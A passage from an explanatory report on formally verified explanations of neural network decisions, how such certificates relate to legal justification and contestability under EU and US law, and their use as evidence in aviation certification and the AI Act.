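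This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for a digit network with seven layers of 200 neurons, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for a traffic-sign network with two convolutional layers. On an aircraft-taxiing network, Bassan and colleagues report 36 seconds, compared with 8,815 for VeriX, but part of the difference comes from using a different verifier.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* deals with checks that time out. VeriX fixes a feature when the verifier finds a counterexample and also when it times out, so the explanation mixes features that matter with features whose relevance is unknown. The paper's tool, FaVeX, reports the two groups separately. In one example, a small network classifies a tumour from nine measurements. The usual method returns features 6, 7 and 9, though it found a counterexample only for feature 6 and timed out on the other two. FaVeX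 marks feature 7 as unknown and lets it keep varying in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. It then finds counterexamples for features 6, 8 and 9.

The difference matters more in large networks. For an MNIST network with roughly 230,000 ReLUs, the usual explanation covered so much of the digit that the researchers called it too large to be meaningful. The pixels with counterexamples covered a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable way to turn the digit into a different one.

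Boumazouza and colleagues start without choosing an order. They point out that testing features separately and then freeing them together is unsound. For the second applicant, freeing any one feature leaves the refusal in place, but freeing two allows an approval. Their tool, FAME, uses CROWN to compute a linear bound on how far each rival class could catch up. Each pixel adds at most a known amount to this bound, so FAME can free any set of pixels whose amounts add up to no more than the available room, as in the loan example. Choosing the set is then a knapsack problem, the standard task of packing as many items as possible within a weight limit.

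CROWN's bounds are loose, so FAME may keep pixels that an exact method would free. Running an adversarial attack, and then VeriX+ if necessary, shows how many such pixels FAME kept. Boumazouza and colleagues claim the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

### When the features are pixels

A sufficient reason for a loan decision is a short phrase, but for an image of a digit it is a set of pixels. In a typical result from VeriX, the network's answer stays the same if 181 pixels keep their exact values and none of the other 603 changes by more than 5%. Wu and colleagues show the fixed pixels in green on the image. For a handwritten 2, they include parts of the white stroke and black background pixels that have to stay dark to rule out a 0 or a 3.

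The number of pixels in an explanation depends heavily on the distance ε, which the analyst chooses. On one digit network, Bassan and colleagues found an average of 59 pixels when ε was 0.007 and 219 when it was 0.012. If ε is small enough for the network to be locally robust, the explanation is empty, because no pixel has to stay fixed. For one handwritten 0, this happened when ε was 1%. A more robust network can therefore have fewer pixels in its explanation at the same ε, and if there are none, the analyst must increase ε to get an explanation.

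There is some evidence that the pixels fall in sensible places. In the traffic-sign data, people had marked where the sign was in each photograph. Bassan and colleagues found that 93% of the pixels in their explanations were inside the marked area, compared with 60% for Anchors. This rules out a network that relies mainly on the surroundings, at least for those images, but it doesn't show whether the network recognises an arrow or just some edges. They also applied their method to safeNLP, where a classifier receives a sentence as 30 numbers. The average explanation contained only 6.67 of these numbers, but the numbers have no everyday meaning.

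Wu and colleagues call size and generation time the two key measures of an explanation's quality. Neither measures whether people who see the pixels can better predict the network's next decision or notice its mistakes, which would take an experiment with users. Con-spec's concept comparisons are closer to the words people use, but they depend on how well CLIP represents each concept.

Explanations can also be useful when nobody reads them. In their work on VeriX+, Wu, Li and colleagues found that the size of an explanation helps to detect wrong answers and inputs unlike the training data, so a monitoring program could use that number automatically.

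### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

All these methods use a proof to establish an explanation of one decision in terms of its inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation to shorten a proof about a network's accuracy on all possible inputs. The explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights the algorithm that the network carries out.

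They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right on 99.92% of all inputs. An attention head gives each number a weight, and in these models the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number goes up by one. Even if the other three numbers are all one below the largest, the largest gets slightly more than half of the total weight. The head then copies the number with the most weight.

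The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million, and requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the way attention mixes its inputs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model succeeds on those, it must also succeed on the mixed sequences built from them. Still shorter proofs rely on the account of the mechanism, for example by treating attention as depending only on the size of each number. They assume the worst possible values for whatever the account leaves out.

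Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. They measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations, and lack of understanding by "unexplained dimensions", the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the assumed structure is right. The table gives five of the results.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
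| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Using the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Same, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Using the mechanism, with looser bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points. Bounding two terms of a sum separately ignores any dependence they share, just as interval arithmetic ignores that the two x's in x − x are equal. In the last row, the small change of moving most of the shared dependence into one term doubles the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

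Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to both require and provide more understanding. For example, replacing part of the model with an average in one proof hardly changed the bound, which shows that this part does little. The evidence for a general link between proof length and understanding comes mostly from the large gaps between the first three rows. The evidence is weaker among the short proofs, because simplifying attention reduces the unexplained dimensions but makes the proof about twice as long. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter in models that fitted the simplified account more closely. This suggests that proofs could be used to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

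Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks trained on group operations, another small mathematical task. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied lacked the ReLU layers found in ordinary language models, and the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about these transformers.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is the accumulation of small errors. The attention weights come from a product of several matrices, each of which has a simple approximation with a small error. In the real model these errors mostly don't add up, but a proof that treats the matrices separately must assume that the errors combine in the worst way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guarantees only a trivial accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small.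 They suggest estimating typical errors instead of bounding the worst case, which would give up the guarantee.

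## From explanation to legal justification

A verifier can prove that a lender's network refuses a loan to every applicant with a low income and a disfavoured postcode. The proof explains how the network reached such a decision, but it doesn't establish whether the lender may refuse people on those grounds. A justification shows that the decision is acceptable under a norm outside the network, such as a statute against discrimination.

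Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that explanations and justifications differ in kind, and explanations alone do not make an algorithmic decision system legitimate. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, connects their distinction to administrative law. In the United States, a court judges a public agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later, but it may not add new ones.

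This rule matters for formal explanations because anyone with the network and the input can compute one long after the decision. If several sufficient reasons each guarantee a refusal, a lender could wait for a complaint and then prove whichever one is easiest to defend. The proof would be correct, but it would not show that the lender had ever relied on that reason. The American rule binds agencies, not private lenders, but an applicant could raise the same objection against either.

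A person who disputes a decision also needs contestability, the ability to challenge it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding a reversal. The information must be strong enough to trigger a review, but it need not be strong enough to overturn the decision. They distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. For a refused loan, the four ideas differ as follows.

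| Purpose | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How did the system reach this output? | Low income and a disfavoured postcode guarantee a refusal |
| Justification | Is the decision acceptable under the norm? | The law lets lenders consider both facts |
| Contestation | Is there reason to review the decision? | The income on file is out of date |
| Recourse | What would change a future decision? | A high income would lead to approval |

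Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, to mean that an institution can defend using a model on the whole population. An institution can meet that standard and still treat one applicant wrongly.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation. Those who made the submissions agreed that contestability protects individuals, but not on what it is. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), by the same researchers, describes a court case in which teachers lacked the information to contest decisions about them. A school district in Houston used a statistical method to rate its teachers and ended some of their contracts. The company behind the method kept the code and methodology secret. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued that this secrecy violated their right to due process.

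Under Australian administrative law, for example, a person affected by a government decision can request a statement of reasons, which should contain findings on the important facts, the evidence for those findings, and the reasons for the decision. A verification certificate provides none of these. It assumes the facts as part of its precondition.

### What European data protection law requires

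Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In the United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

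Custers and Heijne (2022) describe Article 15(1)(h) as giving a person the right to meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision, and about the decision's significance and expected consequences. The controller, the organisation that determines how and why to use the personal data, must provide this information.

Often one company computes a score and another acts on it, so it can be unclear which of them makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely a person is to meet future payments. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a bank or other third party draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that an insufficient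 score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, so people would lose protection if only the bank's final step counted as a decision.

A credit network outputs a score, and a verification certificate about that score doesn't cover the bank's rule for using it. After SCHUFA, the law can treat the score itself as the decision.

The court turned to what people must learn about such a decision in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, sets out the controller's duties:

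- The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal website, reports that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either.
- It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.
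- If the controller believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

Verifiers are well suited to the third item. A verifier might prove, for example, that no monthly income below €2,400 would have reversed a refusal if everything else had stayed the same.

A sufficient reason only partly meets the first item, because it can leave out data that the network used. In the loan example, "low income and high debt" left out the postcode.

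### Other duties to give reasons

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness. As Brandes summarises it, an affected person has a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide this explanation. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the category on which Article 86 depends, to December 2027 and August 2028.

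The Digital Services Act requires something closer to a justification. Under Article 17, an online platform that removes content or restricts an account must tell the user which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, and which legal or contractual ground it applied. It must also connect the facts to that ground by explaining why the content falls under it.

Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons from 25 platforms. Eighteen of them had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked its coding. Still, the findings suggest that organisations often omit this explanation even when the law requires it.

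In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, such as a high ratio of debt to income. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A certificate whose postcondition is "the score stays below the threshold" would therefore not provide the required reasons. A sufficient reason in terms of income and debt would come much closer to meeting the requirement.

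### What explanations contribute to a challenge

An applicant can receive a correct explanation and still have little to argue with. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, analyse this problem by holding decision makers to their own standards. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose probability of repayment is above a threshold τ. For an applicant with features x, the correct decision by that standard is

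approve if P(repays | x) > τ, and refuse otherwise.

The lender doesn't know the true probability and uses a model's estimate instead. It may also have recorded some of the applicant's features wrongly. The applicant can therefore challenge a decision that differs from the one her true features warrant. She has an even stronger case if she would have repaid the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations support much weaker conclusions. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with a monthly income of €2,000 and tells her that €2,010 would have been enough. If two applicants this similar should get the same decision, the network is wrong about one of them. But the error could be the approval at €2,010, in which case her refusal was correct.

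They rank the evidence by what it can establish:

| What the evidence can establish | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The decision is wrong about the person | New facts that outweigh the recorded ones |
| The decision is wrong given the person's features | Errors in the data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Some decision is wrong for similar features | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a correct intuition |
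| Some probability estimate is wrong for similar features | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

A formal proof strengthens an explanation in the third row but does not move it out of that row. An Anchors rule holds only with probability 1 − δ. Suppose the rule leads to refusals, while a correct norm requires approval for some of the same people. This shows that the network makes a mistake nearby only if the cases covered by both the rule and the norm make up more than a share δ of similar cases. Otherwise, they could all be exceptions to the rule. A proven sufficient reason has no exceptions within its stated range, so δ is 0 and any overlap is enough. The overlap still shows only that the network makes a mistake somewhere nearby.

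Stronger evidence often comes from outside the network. Developers could train many equally accurate models that differ in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights. If 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30% of them are wrong about her, whichever decision is right. Unless the lender has a reason to prefer the model it used, that model also has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. A certificate for the lender's network does not affect this argument, because it doesn't cover the other models.

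Certificates matter in disputes about data. Suppose an applicant who was refused a loan proves that her income was €2,050, not €2,000 as recorded. If a certificate shows that the refusal holds for every income from €1,900 to €2,100 with her other data fixed, correcting the record can't change the outcome. If the verifier finds a counterexample at €2,050, she can show that the error caused the refusal.

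New facts can be a reason to change a decision even when the network handled the recorded facts perfectly. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts of her work. A professor can consider these, but a network with a fixed list of inputs can't. They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to submit such evidence, because Article 22 includes the right to express a point of view.

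Their claim about explanations covers errors of prediction and leaves out discrimination, where Huang and Grote show that explanations can be more powerful. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white, that fact alone can be enough to demand a review, whether or not the prediction about his performance was accurate.

A true explanation can leave out discrimination. A company could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that one more year of experience would have been enough, without mentioning that race also affected the decision. Testing each protected characteristic separately can miss discrimination too. For example, a woman who isn't white might have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. With n protected characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, even if each characteristic has only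 two values. A verifier could cover them all with one query that fixes the other inputs and lets the protected characteristics vary.

Simpler measures work better for some errors. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She might discover the mistake from a counterfactual, but only if the bank happens to choose the right one. Showing her the recorded data would be easier and more likely to reveal the error.

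### What 168 legal challenges show

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) surveys 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, in areas such as employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. Stewart found them through legal databases, published enforcement actions, journalism and academic surveys.

Stewart then coded how much evidence the people challenging each decision had obtained. Full access meant having the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant having the outputs or overall patterns. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment or regulatory finding against the defendant, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

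| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, 94% succeeded whether they received a detailed explanation or none. All four people who received a detailed explanation but had no access to evidence lost.

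The US employment regulator obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The regulator could show this pattern because it could compare the software's outputs across many applicants. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, a defendant couldn't examine how a risk assessment had weighted the facts about him, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the assessment's use in his sentencing.

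Stewart warns that the figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers may decline cases they can't prove, and strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart also included enforcement actions only if they ended in a consent decree, a formal finding or a settlement above $50,000, which nearly guarantees that these cases count as successes. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, so well-argued cases were more likely to count as having access.

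A single researcher did all the coding. When the researcher recoded 50 cases two weeks later, the result for access was the same in 94% of them, which measures the researcher's consistency but not whether another person would agree. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of resolved cases without access, with 11 in one table and 13 in another.

Stewart attributes the six failures with full access to Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Stewart concludes from this that a challenger needs both evidence and a law that recognises the claim. The conclusion is plausible, but the six cases support it only weakly. The US Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on the ground that the plaintiffs had not stated a claim of aiding terrorism, not under Section 230.

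The survey is therefore better evidence that people rarely win without access than it is that explanations are useless. Even the first finding is based on very few resolved cases.

Stewart proposes that people rejected by a system should be able to test it with up to 50 queries of their choice. In one invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Huang and Grote make a similar proposal and add that people would often need a case worker to help them choose the queries.

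A query tests one input, so 50 queries can miss an effect that a verifier would find or rule out over a whole range of inputs. But queries let the applicant choose the question. A lender or employer who chooses the property to verify can obtain a valid certificate for something that nobody disputes.

### Why a certificate alone does not justify a decision

Norms concern people, debts and dangers, whereas a certificate concerns numbers. This suggests a general argument:

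1. A certificate concerns only the network's input and output variables.
2. A justification applies a norm from outside the network, and the terms of that norm are concepts.
3. Nobody has verified that the variables correspond to those concepts.

Therefore, a certificate alone does not justify a decision.

Suppose a network classifies photographs of moles, and a verifier proves that the network answers "benign" for every image whose pixel brightness values are close to those of a patient's photograph. The clinic's rule is to refer anyone with a suspicious mole to a specialist. The proof doesn't justify sending the patient home, because nobody has shown that all of these images are of harmless moles.

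The argument also assumes that whoever justifies a decision must show that the terms of the cited rule apply to the case. Without this requirement, a decision maker could cite any rule for any decision. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act makes the requirement explicit for platforms.

### Norms written into a specification

One objection to premise 1 is that a specification can contain a norm. Suppose the law forbids lending to anyone under 18. The precondition can be a recorded age below 18, and the postcondition can be a refusal. A certificate then proves that the network never approves a loan for anyone recorded as under 18, whatever the other inputs are. This is a nearly complete answer to a regulator who asks whether the network follows the age rule. The lender still has to show that the law sets the limit at 18 and that the recorded ages are correct, but ordinary documents can establish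 both.

Most norms are harder to translate into formal properties. One might formalize a ban on racial discrimination as the property that changing the race variable never changes the decision. A network without a race variable satisfies this property automatically, so it could be correctly certified and still discriminate through postcodes, which Huang and Grote note can stand in for race in segregated areas.

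The premise still holds, since even the age certificate concerns only variables. But it matters little when lawmakers have written the norm in terms that the network's inputs record directly.

### Reliability without explanation

Computational reliabilism, which the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend, challenges premise 2. It holds that proven reliability can warrant belief in a computer's output even if nobody can explain that output. A justification would then need a good track record rather than an account of the case in terms of concepts.

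Huang and Grote describe how developers establish such a record. Developers measure a model's errors on test data and use the result to estimate its errors in practice. If the test set is large enough and conditions stay the same, the estimate is sound whether or not anyone understands the model.

Reliabilism gives certificates limited support, because a certificate of local robustness proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A verifier can help show that a network is reliable by ruling out particular failures, but this also requires evidence that the network's outputs are usually right.

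A reliable prediction can also be open to other objections. A prediction that someone will default may be accurate but based on the person's religion, which the lender may not be allowed to consider. The lender then has good reason to believe the prediction but no right to act on it.

A model's overall track record may also be of little use in judging an unusual person's case. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue with 95% accuracy. It rates a vegan man as high risk, and vegan diets are linked to fatigue because they often contain too little iron. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can accept that the model is reliable and still argue that he is among the 5% it gets wrong.

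The reliabilist objection is strongest when the norm concerns reliability. If a regulator requires a braking system to fail less than once in a given number of kilometres, the manufacturer has to prove that the failure rate is below that limit. Nobody needs to know why the network braked on a particular occasion unless something goes wrong.

### Inputs that are already concepts

Premise 3 looks false for networks that work on tabular data. A lender's network may have an input called "income", so a rule about income can refer to that input directly. It doesn't need a second network to find the concept, as a rule about pictures might.

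This removes much of the gap, but a column in a database may still not match the word in the rule. The entry may be wrong, as it was for the mortgage applicant, or it may measure something different from what the rule means. For example, a self-employed person's income can vary greatly from month to month, so a single figure depends on how the lender calculates it.

The output is harder to justify than the inputs. Lenders want to identify unreliable borrowers, but they train networks on records of past repayments. Huang and Grote describe the same problem in health care, where developers used the cost of a patient's treatment to measure how much treatment the patient needed. Cost and need can differ, for example when people can't get the care they need. A certificate about predicted costs would still be valid, and every input could be a familiar concept, but the decision would rest on the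 wrong quantity.

Premise 3 also sets a high standard by requiring verification. If "verified" means "proved", the premise is true of almost every network but matters little, because courts do not require mathematical proof that a number in a database is someone's income. They accept payslips and bank statements, and they can hear evidence about how a lender defines default. If "verified" means "supported by adequate evidence", the premise is often false for income and usually true for pixels.

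### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The conclusion is modest, because hardly any single piece of evidence justifies a decision alone; a payslip, for example, does not. Cases differ in how much evidence is missing and whether anyone can supply it.

| Network and decision | Link between inputs and concepts | What the norm asks for | Force of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice from distances and speeds | Sensors whose accuracy engineers can measure | Safe behaviour | Weak |
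| Refusal of credit from income and debt | Documents for the inputs, but a doubtful measure of reliability | Specific reasons and no discrimination | Moderate |
| Rejection of a job application from its text | A language model's vectors | Relevant grounds and no discrimination | Strong |
| Diagnosis from a photograph | Labelled examples only | A medical assessment of this patient | Strong |

The argument is weakest for the aircraft, because its inputs have physical meaning and the pilot isn't entitled to reasons for each turn. A certificate can't show that the sensors work, but engineers have established methods for testing them.

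In a dispute over a credit decision, how much a verifier can settle depends on the complaint. It can largely settle whether correcting the applicant's income would have changed the decision, but not whether past repayments are a fair measure of reliability or whether the law permits the use of postcodes.

Decisions based on text or images are the hardest to justify, because even the facts of the case reach the network as numbers with no agreed meaning. Specifications that name concepts such as "wheels" partly address this problem, but another model has to measure those concepts. If a hospital used such a specification to defend a diagnosis, the patient could reasonably ask for evidence that the second model recognises a suspicious mole.

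## Where a certificate counts as evidence

A regulator deciding whether to approve an aircraft component asks whether it is fit for use under stated conditions. A certificate suits this question better than it suits a request to explain one decision to one person, because the question and the certificate both cover a whole set of inputs.

### A network that predicts wear

In a joint project called ForMuLA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how certificates could support approval. The project's April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, describes the test case, a convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. Collins also contributed this network to the verification competition. Ground staff use the estimate for maintenance, so the network never steers an aircraft, but too high an estimate could leave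 a worn bearing in service.

The network outputs a number instead of a class, so robustness means that the number hardly changes. For a recorded input x and a tolerance d, the property is

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ d for every allowed x′.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition version allows 2 to 16 input values to change by 5% to 40%. For the monotonicity properties, the input shifts by 5% to 20% in a direction that should move the estimate only one way. For example, signs of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life. The benchmark also contains the if-then rules described earlier.

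An engineer would like these properties to hold for every input the estimator could receive. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced this global requirement with local properties around the points of the test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation with simulations that look for violations. They did not establish how well the neighbourhoods covered by the proofs represent the whole input space, leaving that to later work.

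EASA concluded that formal methods can provide concrete evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

### Where the proof fits in the assurance argument

Developers of conventional aviation software have to trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. These checks make little sense for a neural network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and that tests can easily reach 100% coverage without revealing unintended behaviour. Developers therefore need another way to show that training hasn't introduced such behaviour.

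Cofer, who works at Collins, outlines the process in the draft industry standard. The last column of this table adds what a neural network verifier could contribute.

| Stage | What the developer must show | Possible use of a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The data are complete and representative of the operating conditions | Little, since this is mainly a statistical question |
| Verification of the trained model | The model generalises, is stable and is robust | Proofs of stability and robustness, and sometimes error bounds |
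| Implementation | The software carries out the model's calculations | Little, since traditional methods apply |
| Integration | The model keeps its properties on the aircraft's hardware | Only if the proof accounts for rounding on that hardware |

In an aviation safety case, the terms differ from those in the earlier sections. "Stability" concerns small changes around training points, which is close to local robustness. "Robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers built the system. A certificate of local robustness may therefore be evidence of stability without showing that the system meets the robustness objective.

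Generalisation is performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Developers usually estimate it statistically, but Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* describes how to use abstract interpretation to bound the error across an entire input space with few dimensions. This is stronger than local robustness because it limits how wrong the network can be as well as how much its output can vary.

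The evidence a developer needs also depends on what a failure could cause. Cofer suggests that black-box testing may be enough for functions whose failure has only minor effects. For the most critical functions, he would consider only networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. Formal methods are one of three ways their developers could rule out unintended behaviour, along with traditional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense test data. He doesn't expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet the objectives yet, although perception is what neural networks do best.

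A verifier can also supply evidence against approval. Engineers used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that the network always turns its own aircraft away from another flying in the same direction when the two are less than 2,750 metres apart. But when the other aircraft is approaching and already at the minimum distance, the network may fail to turn its own aircraft away. Developers can correct such a fault before anyone flies with the network.

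### Keeping the system inside the proved region

A certificate gives no protection if an aircraft's neural network receives inputs outside the precondition. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which gives guidance to applicants, therefore calls for systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the operational design domain. If a verifier has proved a property for that whole domain, the monitor also checks whether the proof's precondition holds during operation.

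The domain's shape matters too. A box defined by the lowest and highest values of altitude and speed includes the highest speed at the lowest altitude, which the aircraft may never fly. A property can fail there without any danger to the aircraft. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* proposes replacing the box with a convex hull, the smallest convex shape around a set of points. The hull excludes many impossible combinations, and existing verifiers can handle the resulting linear constraints.

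For networks without such a simple domain, Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest grouping similar training inputs with the same label and proving that the network's answer stays constant in a region around each group's centre. A program can then check during operation whether a new input falls in one of these regions. If it doesn't, the system can trust the network's answer less. They also describe a weaker property that excludes only one particular wrong answer. For a network that rates a driver's reactions as slow, medium or fast, a developer could prove that no input near a "fast" example is labelled "slow", while still allowing "medium".

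Even in aviation, a network with a certificate still needs explanations. EASA's concept paper sets separate objectives for explanations. Developers may need them to detect bias, while pilots and maintenance engineers need understandable information about how the system reached its results. The system must also record enough data for investigators to reconstruct its inputs and outputs from the period before an accident. A robustness proof might help investigators rule out a cause, but they would still need the record.

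### Aviation rules in 2025 and 2026

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The consultation lasted three months. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA also drafted a third issue of its concept paper and accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) still described the third issue as proposed.

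The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also still in development, according to *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026). EASA's objectives don't specify which verifier to use, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. A manufacturer that submits a certificate therefore also has to persuade the authority that the property, the tool and the covered region are adequate.

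### Article 15 and ISO/IEC 24029-2

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may use backup systems or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against attacks, including manipulated training data and adversarial examples.

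Article 15 doesn't require mathematical proof or set a perturbation radius or minimum certified accuracy. A certificate can support a provider's case on adversarial examples, but it addresses only part of what the article requires. Suppose an attacker has manipulated the training data so that a small sticker makes a network misread a stop sign. The network could still be locally robust around every test photograph without a sticker, because the sticker changes some pixels by more than the radius allows.

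Aircraft have their own safety legislation, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Article 108 of the Act requires the EU to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes rules under that legislation. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to these requirements, so the aviation rules are one way Article 15 could influence the evidence manufacturers have to supply.

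ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It asks the assessor to define the set of inputs and then consider up to four kinds of property:

- Stability concerns whether the output stays the same, or nearly the same, across the set.
- Sensitivity concerns how much the output can change when the inputs change.
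- Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output, so that a person can judge whether they should.
- Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly can get into a particular state, such as a collision.

The first two are easy to express as properties covered in this report. For relevance, a verifier can measure a pixel's influence on the output, but a person has to judge whether that influence is appropriate.

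The standard describes how to obtain a proof with formal methods, but it doesn't require anyone to use them. The first part of the same series also covers statistical and empirical methods, and EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) lists all three approaches. The standard could gain more legal weight through Article 40 of the AI Act, under which a system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. An international standard doesn't automatically become a harmonised standard.

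### Fairness as a property

A specification can also express part of a legal concept. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe individual fairness as the requirement that similar people receive similar outputs. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) gave it a precise form in *Fairness Through Awareness*:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y.

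Here M(x) is the system's output for x, which may be a probability distribution over decisions. The function d measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how different their outputs are. A poor choice of d weakens the formula. If d assigns a large difference to applicants from different postcodes, the system can treat them very differently and still satisfy the formula.

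Verifiers often use the simpler property from the previous section, that changing a protected characteristic never changes the decision. If F is the network's decision, a is the protected characteristic and z contains everything else, the property is

F(a, z) = F(a′, z) for all a, a′ and z.

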